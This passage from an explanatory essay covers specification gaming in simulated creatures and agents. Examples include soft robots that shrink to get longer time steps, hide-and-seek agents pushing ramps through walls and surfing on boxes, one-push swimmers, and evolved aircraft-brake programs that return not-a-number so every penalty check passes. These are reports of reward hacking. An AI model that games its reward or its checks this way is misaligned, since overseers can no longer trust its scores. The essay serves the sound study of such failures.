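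Sims's published simulator avoided this problem by treating each creature as a single chain of joints. The parts can move only as the joints allow, so they can't come apart.

### Measuring the drift in real engines

In 2015 Erez, Tassa and Todorov, in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, compared Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX on the same simulated bodies. They acknowledged that they had developed MuJoCo and offered to share their code so that others could check the results. One test used the "astronaut", a humanoid floating without gravity. With its muscles, joint limits and contacts switched off, its energy should stay constant once it is moving. Another test used a chain of five bodies joined by frictionless hinges.

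They measured the drift at time steps from 1/64 of a millisecond to 32 milliseconds and plotted it against simulation speed. MuJoCo's Runge-Kutta integrator conserved energy better than everything else by orders of magnitude. This advantage disappeared once bodies touched each other, because the errors then have other causes.

The results for momentum were more mixed. ODE conserved the astronaut's angular momentum very well despite using an Euler method, probably because of how it handled the forces that arise in rotating bodies. PhysX and Havok left out some of those forces, since game developers value stability more than accuracy. The engines that stored each body separately conserved linear momentum most accurately, while MuJoCo, which worked with joint angles, drifted more.

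When creatures are scored on distance, drift in linear momentum may be a worse error than drift in energy. The twitching swimmers needed water to turn their surplus energy into travel, but a creature whose total momentum drifts can travel without pushing on anything. Simulating the body with joint angles keeps its parts from separating but makes this drift possible.

Physics engines still have this problem. *GAUGE* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) simulated a swinging metal ball for 3,000 frames, or 100 seconds, using the default settings of three current engines. The ball's energy should have stayed constant, but it fell by 3.4% in Isaac Sim and 2.2% in Newton, and rose by 4.1% in Genesis.

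A 4% gain over 100 seconds would hardly help a creature in a ten-second trial. Genesis also gave the pendulum a period about two and a half times too long, so its integrator may not be the only cause. But the real pendulum swung back and forth in just over a second, and the Euler example shows that the error in a slow motion can be a poor guide to the error in a fast one. Wang and colleagues chose a motion that was easy to measure, while selection favours whichever motion gains the most energy.

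Most engine developers have moved away from explicit Euler, the integrator that caused Sims trouble. DART's *Numerical Methods Primer* says the engine uses semi-implicit Euler by default and traces many simulations that explode or drift to numerical causes. The developers of featherstone, a small open-source library, still include explicit Euler but recommend it only for comparison and debugging. *Mechanical Models II*, part of the manual for the ArtiSynth simulator, also lists it but notes that it is unstable for stiff systems.

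MuJoCo's current documentation describes several subtler ways for simulated bodies to gain energy. If the simulator calculates the forces in a fast-spinning, lopsided body from old values, the body's energy can grow until the simulation fails. MuJoCo's recommended integrator now corrects this for free bodies with no joints attached, so their spin gains energy only when a force acts on them. In September 2026 the developers added another integrator, which keeps stiff springs stable at much longer time steps but adds some damping.

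The correction for spinning bodies does not cover every jointed body. MuJoCo's examples include a complicated pendulum whose simulation quickly diverges under the recommended integrator. RK4 conserves the pendulum's energy well, while a slower implicit method makes it lose energy. The developers reasonably regard fast-spinning pendulums as uncommon in robotics, but an evolving population could produce one if such a body scored well.

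## Collision errors in soft robots and hide-and-seek agents

Most physics engines check for contact only once per time step, so simulated bodies would sink into each other even with a perfect integrator. The push that then separates them can add energy, and the amount depends on how deep the overlap is.

### The cost of a late check

A foot moving down at 3 metres per second travels 3 centimetres in a time step of 0.01 seconds and 3 millimetres in a step of 0.001 seconds. It can sink at most that far into the ground before the engine detects the contact, and on average it sinks about half as far.

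An impulse, like the kicks Sims used for fast impacts, depends on how fast the foot arrived, but the force of a penalty spring grows with depth. If k is the stiffness of the spring and d is the depth, the spring holds this much energy:

E = ½kd²

A real foot would lose that much energy while compressing the spring. The simulated foot sank without resistance, so the energy in the spring did not come from the foot's motion. An overlap ten times as deep adds 100 times as much energy. The table shows the worst case for a 1-kilogram foot that lands at 3 metres per second, with 4.5 joules of kinetic energy, on a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre.

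| Time step | Deepest overlap before detection | Free energy in the spring | Share of the foot's own energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 s | 6 cm | 18 J | 400% |
| 0.01 s | 3 cm | 4.5 J | 100% |
| 0.005 s | 1.5 cm | 1.1 J | 25% |
| 0.001 s | 3 mm | 0.045 J | 1% |

If the engine calculates the rest of the bounce accurately, the foot in the 0.01-second row leaves the ground at 4.2 metres per second and rises 92 centimetres instead of 46. Over many landings at random moments, the gain averages a third of the worst case.

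The integrator can turn this gain into a loss. Semi-implicit Euler conserves the energy of an ordinary spring well, but a contact spring switches on and off partway through a step. With this integrator, a 0.01-second step and a spring 1.5 times as stiff as before, a foot that is the full 3 centimetres deep when the collision is detected bounces off with 56% more energy. If the foot is 1.5 centimetres deep, it loses 23% of its energy. With a 0.001-second step, landings change the energy by at most about 0.4%.

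If a programmer drops a simulated ball from random heights, collision errors will add energy to some bounces and remove it from others, and the programmer might reasonably accept the average. Evolving creatures don't land at random moments, because selection favours bodies and rhythms that meet the ground when the error adds energy.

A fast-moving foot can also pass through a thin wall. The ground fills all the space below a certain height, so the engine always finds a foot that has gone under it. But a foot 1 centimetre wide that moves 3 centimetres per step towards a wall 1 centimetre thick gets past it on about a third of approaches without any check finding an overlap. When a check does find one, the shortest way out may be through the far side. At 3 millimetres per step, the foot can't skip the wall.

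### Soft robots that shrank to get a longer time step

Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, bred robots made of soft cubic cells, with up to 10 cells along each side. Two of the four materials acted as muscles that swelled and shrank in opposite rhythms, and the other two were supports, one soft and one stiff. The robots had no neurons, so the arrangement of the cells determined how they moved. Each robot's score was the distance its centre of mass travelled during ten cycles of swelling and shrinking.

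Each run had 30 robots and lasted 1,000 generations. This took 30,000 trials, as many as one of Sims's 100-generation runs. Cheney and colleagues did 35 runs for each version of the experiment, or around a million trials, so the simulator had to be fast.

They used VoxCAD, which Hiller and Lipson (2012) describe in *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects*. VoxCAD treats each cell as a small mass and joins neighbouring cells with springy beams. It uses semi-implicit Euler integration, which becomes unstable if the time step is too long for the stiffest and lightest parts. A very stiff floor would therefore have required very short time steps. Hiller and Lipson instead made the floor only as stiff as the cell touching it, and acknowledged that this "allows significant floor penetration in some cases".

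The compromise made sense for automated design, which needs a great many trials. On one processor thread, VoxCAD calculated about 122 steps per second for an object of 4,000 cells. Hiller and Lipson checked the simulator against textbook results for bending and vibrating beams and found close agreement, but those tests didn't involve the floor.

According to Lehman and colleagues, who include Cheney and three of his co-authors on the 2013 paper, the simulator also saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. Evolution shrank the robots to only a few cells. With the longer steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground between collision checks, and the engine's corrective push threw them back up. This made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

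The robots' genotype probably made shrinking easy. It was a small network of mathematical functions that took a cell's coordinates and determined whether the cell existed and what it was made of. Changing one number in the network could remove cells all over the body. If the remaining cells formed several separate pieces, the program kept only the most central one, so a robot could lose most of its body in a single generation.

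The advantage of shrinking also grew quickly. If a smaller body's time step was three times as long, its lowest cells could sink three times as deep at the same speed, and the contact spring could store nine times as much spurious energy. The smaller body also had less mass to move.

Vertical bouncing alone doesn't carry a robot forward, but VoxCAD's friction rule probably explains the drift. A cell pressed into the floor grips it until the sideways force exceeds a limit that grows with the pressure, and the cell loses its grip when it bounces off. A lopsided robot that swells in one direction while pressed down and shrinks back while in the air would creep along, like a toy that scoots on vibrating bristles.

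The robot's own body determined how accurately it was simulated. The scoring rule had nothing to do with the time step, but a mutation that removed cells changed both the robot and the physics used to judge it. Selection could therefore favor a small robot either because its body moved well or because its simulation was poor, and the score alone wasn't enough to tell which.

Sims's adaptive integrator also let creatures influence the time step, but more safely, because violent twitching shortened it. VoxCAD based the step on the size of the body and did not check how far the cells had sunk.

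Hiller and Lipson describe the time step differently. Their formula uses the stiffest connection and the lightest cell in the body, not the number of cells. A small robot made only of soft cells could still get a longer step than a large one containing stiff cells. But the formula keeps the step so short that, even without damping, a single bouncing cell could gain less than 1% of its energy per bounce. Cheney's team therefore probably used a modified rule, as the account by Lehman and colleagues implies.

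The 2013 paper does not mention the vibrating robots. One of its variants would have encouraged small bodies even without the longer step, because it reduced a robot's score in proportion to its number of cells. A robot with 400 of the 1,000 possible cells was credited with 60% of the distance it travelled, while a robot with 10 cells was credited with 99%. Cheney and colleagues also list a gait called "Jitter", which evolved only in runs with some penalty on the body. Despite its name, they describe a motion that the robot's muscles could produce, in which a long robot pushes itself forward by bouncing its large back section up and down.

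The team made three repairs:

- They increased the damping when cells touched the ground, so that each contact absorbed more energy.
- They raised the minimum size of a robot.
- They changed the calculation of the time step to reduce how far cells sank into the ground.

The third repair addressed the cause by reducing penetration, which gave bodies of any size less free energy. The minimum size ruled out the smallest bodies, but larger ones could still exploit whatever advantage remained. Damping was easy to add because VoxCAD already had a setting for it, ranging from none to enough to stop a bounce completely. But strong damping also takes energy from robots that hop with their own muscles, so it can push evolution away from legitimate gaits.

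### Sims's jumpers and the robots that climbed walls

Sims had found an error in his simulator's code for detecting and handling collisions two decades earlier. According to Lehman and colleagues, some of the creatures he bred for jumping brought the corners of two body parts together in a way that triggered the error, which threw the creatures into the air. After Sims patched it, his creatures evolved other ways of moving.

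A real animal can't lift itself by knocking its knees together. The knees push on each other with equal and opposite forces, so its centre of mass doesn't rise unless it also pushes on the ground. A simulated creature can lift itself this way if the physics engine mishandles the collision. The engine may apply unequal forces to the two parts, which creates momentum from nothing. Or it may push them apart much too hard, so that one part hits the ground and the ground throws the creature upwards.

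Corners are a likely place for either mistake. The direction of the push is obvious when two flat faces meet, but when two corners meet, many directions are about equally plausible, and a tiny change in position can change which one the engine uses. The overlap between the two parts may also be slight along one direction and deep along another.

Sims scored jumpers by their maximum height during a trial, so a single faulty contact that launched a creature could earn it a very high score. He also mentions using the average height of the creature's lowest part over the trial instead. Suppose one creature is thrown 5 metres up once in ten seconds, and another makes 7-centimetre jumps without pausing. The first scores about 70 times as much as the second by maximum height, and about 14 times as much by average height. Averaging reduces the advantage, but selection would still favour the thrown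 creature.

Robots in the video game *NERO* (NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives) evolved to exploit a collision fault continuously. Players trained a team of robots whose controllers evolved during play. The developers encouraged players to put up walls so that the robots would learn to walk around them. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that took them straight up the walls and over the top. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in Torque, the game's engine, but do not explain how the bug worked. After the developers fixed it, the robots walked around the walls.

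Unlike in Sims's experiments, people watched the robots in *NERO* throughout evolution. A viewer could easily spot a robot walking up a wall, but a program that recorded only whether the robot reached the other side would have counted the climb as a success.

### Agents that exploited a game of hide-and-seek

All of these cases involved evolution, but OpenAI reported similar behaviour from agents trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts one program by trial and error instead of breeding a population. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo.

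Each game had one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. A game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Each hider then earned 1 point per step if the whole team was out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite score. Agents received no points for using the objects.

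**Running away.** In an early version, the arena had no boundary. Hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run away with it, keeping it between themselves and the seekers for the rest of the game. This account comes from *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues. Baker and colleagues describe the shields as boxes. The trade publication Packt Hub, summarising the company's announcement, also says the hiders took a box, but only in rare cases.

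The trick works because the hiders run as fast as the seekers, who can't make up the lost time. It is a fitness loophole, since running away behind a shield would also work in a perfectly accurate simulator. The researchers added walls around the arena and a 10-point penalty for going too far outside it.

The penalty's effect depends on how often it applies. A hider scores 2 points more for each step it spends hidden rather than in view, so it would make up for a single penalty of 10 after five steps. A penalty at every step outside would exceed anything it could gain by hiding.

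Even with a penalty, hiders sometimes kept using shields. Baker and colleagues tested simpler arenas without walls. When one hider played one seeker from varied starting positions, training never got past the second of the six stages seen in the full game. The hiders ran away, using boxes as movable shields.

**Pushing ramps through walls.** Seekers learned to use ramps to climb into the hiders' shelters. Some hiders then learned to get rid of the ramps by pushing them into the corner of the arena at the right angle, which forced them through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Dharna and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the hiders "abuse the contact physics of MuJoCo" to do this.

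This fault probably differs from the one that lets a fast foot skip a thin wall, because an agent can push a ramp slowly and steadily. MuJoCo's contacts are slightly soft, so a strong enough push forces an object some way into a wall. In a corner, two walls push on the ramp in different directions. Once the ramp is more than halfway through one of them, the shortest way out may be on the far side.

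In a simpler version of the game, Baker and colleagues penalised agents that took an object out of the arena. The penalty removes the benefit of the exploit, although objects can still pass through the wall. Seekers also exploited faulty contacts. Packt Hub reports that they could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Sims's jumpers did something similar with their own corners.

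**Surfing on boxes.** Hiders also learned to defend legitimately against ramps by dragging them to the edge of the arena and locking them there. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last new strategy. But after 380 million games, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and move the box to the hiders' shelter while standing on it.

This worked because the program applied a force directly to an agent whenever it chose to move, whether or not it was touching the ground. If the agent was holding the box beneath it, the force moved them both. A person standing on a box can't do this, because pushing the box forward with their feet pushes them backward, whereas the simulated force came from outside both the agent and the box.

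The physics engine, MuJoCo, calculated the effects of that force correctly, but the movement rule the researchers had written for the agents was wrong. Surfing still counts as a simulator exploit because it would not work in a world with accurate physics. The direct fix would be to apply the force only when an agent is touching the ground.

Baker and colleagues kept the rule, and the hiders adapted by locking every box before building a shelter. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reports that this happened after about 458 million games. The defence was only partly effective. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes, and the hiders' average score kept falling. An opponent can make an exploit less effective, but the fault stays in the simulator, and agents may still find other ways to use it.

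### Whether such exploits need evolution

The hide-and-seek agents show that simulated creatures can exploit collision errors without evolving. They had no genotypes, mutations or offspring. Each agent chose its actions with a neural network that assigned a probability to every possible action. After each batch of games, the training algorithm raised the probability of actions that had led to more reward than expected and lowered the probability of the others. Baker told Quanta Magazine that "we aren't doing evolution in this environment", but he compared learning a useful skill to keeping a beneficial mutation.

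Simulator exploits can arise in similar ways in evolution and reinforcement learning. Evolution varies creatures' genotypes and reinforcement learning varies an agent's actions, but both score the variations and repeat whatever scored well, whether the score came from skill or from a fault in the simulator.

Takeover time applies to evolving populations but not to the main hide-and-seek experiments, because all agents in those experiments used copies of the same network. Once training had made surfing likely, every seeker could surf. The slow part was finding and strengthening the strategy.

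Reinforcement learning can also reward part of an exploit. Sims's program gave each creature one score at the end of its trial. The seekers received points at every step, so a seeker that happened to slide a short way on a box and saw a hider was rewarded immediately. Without that reward, the seekers would have had to complete a long sequence of unusual actions by luck to learn to surf.

A larger training run can also reach much rarer faults. Most runs of Sims's size would miss a fault that occurs once in a million trials, but it would appear about 380 times in 380 million games if the odds stayed the same. The odds wouldn't stay exactly the same, because the agents' behaviour changed throughout training.

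Which exploits are possible depends on what the search can change. The soft robots could shrink to get a longer time step because their bodies were part of the search, whereas the hide-and-seek agents had fixed, spherical bodies. A reinforcement learning system that designed bodies could also shrink them for this purpose if its simulator set the time step the same way.

Dharna and colleagues describe another case in which the two approaches found similar tricks. Researchers wanted a simulated humanoid to discover many ways of walking, which they classified by how long each foot touched the ground. They removed the usual rule that ended a trial when the body dropped too low. The humanoid fell over and moved forward on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. Years earlier, an evolutionary algorithm had produced a gait in which a simulated six-legged robot flipped onto its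 back and walked on its elbows.

This pair is weaker evidence that evolution and reinforcement learning behave alike, because the humanoid's training algorithm combined reinforcement learning with a search for varied behaviours, an idea from evolutionary research. Hide-and-seek is the cleaner case, and shows that reinforcement learning can find collision exploits without evolution, but not that it finds them as easily. Measuring that would require running both methods on the same task in the same faulty simulator, with the same number of trials.

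## A rebuild on a commercial physics engine: one-push swimmers and exploding bodies

Sims wrote his own physics simulator and ran it on a supercomputer, and for several years few researchers repeated his experiment. By 1999 an ordinary PC was fast enough, and companies were selling ready-made physics engines. Tim Taylor and Colm Massey of MathEngine, one of these companies, rebuilt Sims's system on its engine in 1999 and early 2000. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* (Taylor and Massey, 2001) describes their failures in unusual detail. Their creatures evolved to swim and crawl, but many runs got stuck on creatures that scored well without sustained movement, and some creatures moved so violently that their bodies flew apart.

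### What they copied and what they changed

Most of the settings were the same as Sims's. A population of 300 evolved for 50 to 100 generations, and the top 20% passed unchanged into the next generation. Offspring filled the other 240 places, in Sims's proportions of copies, crossovers and grafts.

Unlike Sims, Taylor and Massey chose each parent by drawing two creatures and taking the better one 90% of the time. If the draws came from the whole population, the best creature would win about 1.4 of the 240 tournaments. The next generation would then have about 2.4 carriers of its strategy, including the creature itself, compared with at least five under Sims's scheme. Even so, if mutation didn't break the strategy, the creature's descendants would make up more than half of the population after six generations and nearly all of it after nine, with more than 40 generations still to run.

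The bodies had at most 4 to 10 parts, each a cylinder with rounded ends, because the engine could check that shape for collisions quickly. The controller set a target angle for each joint to push towards, instead of setting the force as Sims's controllers had, and useful movements evolved much faster. The time step was generally 0.05 seconds, between 1.5 and 7.5 times as long as Sims's typical steps. Trials lasted 10 to 50 simulated seconds, and a run took four to eight hours on one PC.

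### One push and a long glide

The simplest score was the distance a creature's centre of mass moved during the trial. In water, this often favoured creatures that gave one strong push at the start and then coasted to a halt. Most random creatures in the first generations barely moved, so the one-push swimmers ranked near the top.

A single push is probably easy to evolve because it needs no rhythm. A joint that receives a constant signal swings to the matching angle and stays there.

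Some illustrative numbers show how well a glide can score. The drag in this water grew with the square of a part's sideways speed. Suppose that a push takes a creature to a speed v₀ of 2 metres per second, and that drag then slows it at a rate of κv², with κ equal to 1 per metre. After t seconds it has glided

x = ln(1 + κv₀t) / κ

The table compares it with a creature that paddles steadily at 0.2 metres per second.

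| Score | One push, then a glide | Steady paddling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance in 10 seconds | 3.0 m | 2.0 m |
| The same, with the last third counted three times | 3.8 m | 3.3 m |
| Distance in 50 seconds | 4.6 m | 10 m |

The paddler overtakes the glider after about 18 seconds. The first paddlers to evolve would probably be slower, and one swimming at 0.05 metres per second would need almost 110 seconds to catch up.

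Sims had given extra weight to speed late in the trial to prevent this. Taylor and Massey tried similar weighting and saw some improvement, but populations still got stuck fairly often. In the example, the last third of the trial would have to count nearly five times as much as the rest for the paddler to win. Weighting also only re-ranks existing creatures, so a one-push swimmer can still rank first if no early creature repeats its stroke.

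Once one-push swimmers filled the population, often no easy mutation raised their score. To push again, a swimmer has to bring its limb back, and a return stroke at the same speed pushes the body backward as hard as the first stroke pushed it forward. The swimmer ends up near where it started and scores less than with one push. With this kind of drag, unlike Sims's, a fast stroke and a slow return would work, but a mutant benefits only if it has both the rhythm and the difference in speed.

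Taylor and Massey made rhythmic movement more likely by increasing the share of oscillating components in random controllers. They also tried dividing the population into partly separate groups, but ran too few experiments to tell whether this helped.

A later rebuild of Sims's system suggests that the main hurdle is evolving a rhythmic movement. In *A virtual creatures model for studies in artificial evolution*, Miconi and Channon gave their land creatures simple neurons and no ready-made oscillators. Scores stayed low until some creature evolved an oscillating movement, then rose quickly, and the population tended to settle early on that type of creature. Of 15 runs, one never produced effective movement and another did so only very late.

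Settling early can lead to worse results even after a rhythm has evolved. Mertan and Cheney (2024), in *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control*, compared two ways of evolving simulated soft robots. In one, body and controller evolved together. In the other, only the body evolved, and the muscles alternated between expanding and contracting in a fixed pattern. The fixed controller did better in all four settings tested, because evolution found good bodies that it had missed when the controller was changing too. These robots lived in a two-dimensional world, so the result may not carry over fully to Taylor and Massey's swimmers.

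### How long a trial should last

Taylor and Massey thought that longer trials might have favoured repeated strokes in some runs. But 50 generations of ten-second trials already add up to more than 30 hours of simulated time, and 50-second trials would add up to five times as much.

They also pointed out that no trial length proves that a behaviour will continue. A creature that stops after 60 seconds gets the same score in a 50-second trial as one that would swim forever. Selection therefore doesn't favour the second creature, and mutations that make a creature stop after the trial ends don't lower its score.

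Reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that depends on when the trial ends. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper and included the remaining time among its inputs. It learned to hop forward and then dive as time ran out. The dive gained some extra distance but would have ended in a fall if the trial had continued.

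Their remedy was to stop treating the cut-off as the end of the task. The training algorithm adds to the rewards collected so far an estimate of what the final state is still worth:

v(s) = E[G + γ^(T−t) v(S_T)]

Here G is the reward collected between the present time t and the cut-off T, S_T is the state at the cut-off, and γ is a factor slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. If the hopper is about to fall at the cut-off, its final state has little value. A hopper trained with this rule on 200-step episodes could keep going for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

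Giving more weight to late speed is a crude version of the same idea, since it uses speed at the end of the trial as a proxy for future movement. But a hopper that dives at the end is also moving fast, so the weighting would reward the dive.

Taylor and Massey saved time by ending bad trials early. They stopped a trial a third of the way through if the creature hadn't moved at all, and halfway through if it had moved less than a fifth as far as the weakest of the previous generation's top 20% had moved in a full trial.

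The halfway rule could have worked against clumsy paddlers. If the weakest of the top creatures had glided 3 metres in ten seconds, a newcomer would have needed to cover 0.6 metres in the first five, and a paddler moving at 0.1 metres per second would have failed. This would have mattered little in Sims's scheme, because a creature so far behind would not have survived anyway. In Taylor and Massey's scheme, creatures outside the top 20% could still win tournaments and have offspring, and the paddler would have beaten the many creatures that barely moved.

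A more general stopping rule might avoid some of this. In *Generalized Early Stopping in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, Arza, Le Goff and Hart (2023) propose one that uses only the score at each time step. It saved up to 75% of the computing time in their tests, and that time could be used for longer trials. But a creature that has stopped gliding still keeps the distance it covered, so the rule would not lower its rank.

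### Unfolding bodies and the cost of careful scoring

In some runs the creatures started folded up and unfolded in one direction, which moved their centre of mass. If a creature with eight one-metre parts is folded like a concertina and straightens while one end stays in place, its centre of mass moves from about half a metre to 4 metres from that end. Like the falling towers, it gains distance from its size and can do so only once.

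As an alternative, Taylor and Massey tried scoring each creature by the distance moved by whichever part had moved least. The unfolding creature would score nothing, because one end stayed still. Unlike in Krčah's lowest-block rule, the part to measure was chosen after the trial. This score would still reward a one-push swimmer, since all its parts glide together.

Measuring distance at several moments raised another problem. If movement in any direction counted, a creature could score well by swimming in circles. If only one direction counted, the designer had to choose it, and a good swimmer that headed elsewhere would score badly.

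Taylor and Massey wrote that, whatever rule they used, "there often seems to be a way for creatures to score highly on it" without behaving as the designer had hoped. They presumed that a careful enough rule could give every unwanted behaviour a low score. But they had built the system to produce creatures from a simple description of the goal, and a long list of exceptions would defeat that aim. They thought they had at least partly achieved it, because simple rules sometimes worked.

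Detailed rules have a second drawback. As Taylor explains in *Artificial Life Techniques for Generating Controllers for Physically Modelled Characters*, evolution can start only if at least one random creature in the first generation scores above zero, and the more complicated the rule, the less likely that is. Scoring creatures by their least-moved part has the same drawback. A random creature with one flailing limb may shift its centre of mass a little while another part hardly moves, so it would score almost nothing.

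I think their objection is strongest for a system meant to handle many different goals. For movement alone, the designer can reuse corrections such as the least-moved part or Sims's settling phase, but someone still has to notice each new way the creatures cheat. Taylor and Massey often looked at a run after a few generations and continued only if interesting creatures seemed to be evolving, so human judgment as well as the fitness function helped select the creatures in their published pictures.

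### Bodies that flew apart

Some creatures made movements too forceful for the engine to calculate. MathEngine stored each part as a separate body, so it had to correct any gaps that opened at the joints. For example, a limb might turn at 5 radians per second with its centre half a metre from the joint. The centre should follow an arc, but if the engine moves it in a straight line for a step of 0.05 seconds, a gap of 1.6 centimetres opens at the joint. At 20 radians per second, or about three turns a second, the gap is 24 centimetres. To close that gap in one step, the engine has to move the parts together at about 5 metres per second, which can open new gaps at other joints.

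When the errors grew too large, the engine could no longer find forces that satisfied all the joint constraints. The integrator then produced wrong velocities, and the parts flew off in random directions, a failure Taylor and Massey called exploding.

They limited the forces at the joints, but creatures still sometimes exploded. Even with limited force, a limb can reach a high speed over many steps. So they added two checks. They counted the warnings the engine issued when it was close to failing, and aborted a creature's trial when its count passed a threshold. They also aborted a trial immediately if it showed signs of an explosion, such as very high velocities.

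Without these checks, an explosion could have earned a very high score. If eight equal parts flew off at 100 metres per second in random directions, their centre of mass would typically move at about 35 metres per second and travel about 350 metres in a ten-second trial.

A newer version of MathEngine was much more stable, but Taylor and Massey also found weaknesses in Havok, a rival engine. They concluded that any evolutionary system of this kind would need stability checks, whichever engine it used. Their conclusion is more credible because their employer sold one of the engines.

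They also pointed to an independent review, Hecker's (2000) *Product Review of Physics Engines, Parts One and Two*, which describes 12 stress tests of MathEngine, Havok and a third engine, Ipion. MathEngine added energy to a stack of boxes and crashed when the stack had more than about a dozen. Ipion let boxes fall through a narrowing chute that should have stopped them. In another test, a 5,000-kilogram box hung from a 5-kilogram box, which hung from a fixed point. With stiffer joints, Havok's simulation gained energy and exploded when anything pushed the heavy box.

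Hecker's tests were deliberately difficult, so they don't show how often the engines failed in ordinary use. But a random genotype can easily put a tiny part between two large ones, and a run tests thousands of bodies.

### Aborting a trial or repairing the engine

Aborting a trial removes a creature that has passed the warning threshold, but a creature one warning below it keeps its whole score, including any distance it gained from the errors. If fast movement scores well, selection can therefore push a population to just below the threshold and keep it there.

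Taylor and Massey don't report this happening, but an experiment on the same engine shows that it is possible. The biologist Thomas Ray bred most of his creatures by eye, without a scoring rule. *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets* describes how he started with an almost motionless creature made of panels and bars and chose the offspring that moved most. One of them exploded, which was more movement than any of the others had shown, so he bred from it and then chose descendants that lasted longer before exploding.

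After several generations the explosions stopped. The resulting creature, Ladder13, shook until its parts scattered and spun, and then pulled itself back together. Ray describes it as balanced on the edge of exploding. He had selected for movement and against explosions, as a distance score combined with an abort rule does automatically.

A shorter time step would come closer to fixing the problem. With a step of 0.01 seconds, the limb turning at 20 radians per second would open a gap of 1 centimetre instead of 24, and every creature would gain less from the error, including those that never triggered a warning. But the physics calculation takes most of the computing time, so a run that now takes four to eight hours would take roughly 20 to 40.

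Aborting a trial saves time, but it can remove creatures that move fast for legitimate reasons. A fixed limit on warnings is also stricter in longer trials. A creature that causes one warning every 50 steps collects 4 in a ten-second trial and 20 in a 50-second trial. Lengthening trials to discourage one-push swimmers could therefore eliminate vigorous swimmers too.

Later researchers also restricted what their creatures could do. To keep the simulation stable, Chaumont and colleagues let each joint bend in only one way. Miconi and Channon limited the force of each joint's motor and capped its target speed at 4 radians per second. At that speed, a joint turns only about 2 degrees in each 0.01-second step of their simulation. Some of their creatures still evolved to bounce along the ground with very quick oscillations.

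## Number overflow and game bugs found by evolved controllers

Integration and collision errors vary in size. A creature can gain a little energy from one at first and more later, and a shorter time step makes the error smaller. But a controller either triggers a fault in the software around the physics or doesn't, so the reward can jump from zero to a perfect score.

### Aircraft brakes with a perfect score

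In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software engineer at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, was evolving programs to brake landing aircraft. In the system described in Feldt (1998), *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, an aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a computer sets the brake pressure on the drums. After every 10 metres of cable, the evolved program received the length of cable unwound and the speed of the drums, and returned the pressure for the next 10 metres.

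The program had to stop aircraft of 4,000 to 25,000 kilograms within 335 metres, without knowing their mass. The most energetic aircraft had 88 million joules of kinetic energy, so stopping it took an average force of about 263 kilonewtons. The same force would slow the lightest aircraft at 6.7 g, above the pilot's limit of 2.8 g. Each program controlled 25 simulated landings and received penalty points for breaking limits on distance, cable force, hook force and deceleration, so a perfect score was zero.

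According to Lehman and colleagues, Feldt expected evolution to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator.

Lehman and colleagues, including Feldt, blame an overflow. A computer stores a number in a fixed amount of space, and some types of number return to zero when they grow too large for it. For example, an 8-bit counter can hold 0 to 255, so adding 1 to 255 gives 0. Similarly, an enormous braking force could roll over to zero, and the simulator would record no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot.

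But an aircraft with no force on it would run off the end of the tape, which also cost points. An earlier account by Feldt (2002), in *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms*, explains the perfect score better. The programs returned "not-a-number" at a particular point in the simulation. Computers use this value for undefined results, such as zero divided by zero. Any sum or product that includes it is also not-a-number, so one bad pressure value can make the force, speed and position not-a-number too.

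Comparisons also go wrong, because the answer to whether not-a-number is greater than any other number is always no. Feldt does not give the simulator's code, but a simple check of the cable limit would behave like this:

| Cable force | Is it above 360 kilonewtons? | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 kilonewtons | No | None |
| 400 kilonewtons | Yes | High |
| Not-a-number | No | None |

Checks of the stopping distance and the pilot's deceleration would fail in the same way, so a single meaningless value could pass all of them.

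The 2002 account is probably more accurate. Feldt wrote it only five years after the event, and his programs used Java floating-point numbers, which become "infinity" when they grow too large instead of rolling over to zero. The two accounts may also describe the same fault, since subtracting infinity from infinity gives not-a-number.

Feldt reports that every program in the population soon used the exploit. His populations held 1,000 programs, and he chose parents in tournaments of five. With those settings, the takeover formula predicts that the best program will spread through the population in between five and six generations. He found the fault by tracing one simulated landing step by step. He then corrected it, checked the rest of the simulator for similar faults and started again.

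The published results show how hard the task was without the exploit. Feldt ran evolution 80 times, for 200 generations each, and tested the best program from each run on 10,000 landings. The best of these 80 programs passed 96% of the landings and the worst passed 64%. A nearly perfect score after a few generations was therefore good evidence of a bug, but only to someone who knew roughly how hard the problem should be.

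Testing the simulator on many kinds of aircraft would not have exposed the fault, because it depended on what the controller returned. Feldt's 10,000 landings covered 100 masses at 100 speeds each, but a sensible controller never returns not-a-number. A tester who fed the simulator random 64-bit patterns as pressures would hit that value about once in 2,048 tries, but would never hit it with random pressures within the brake's normal range.

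The fault also threatened the purpose of the experiment. Feldt wanted many different programs for the same job, so that a majority could outvote one that failed. But they all evolved in one simulator, which he warned was a single point of failure.

### Two exploits in Q*bert

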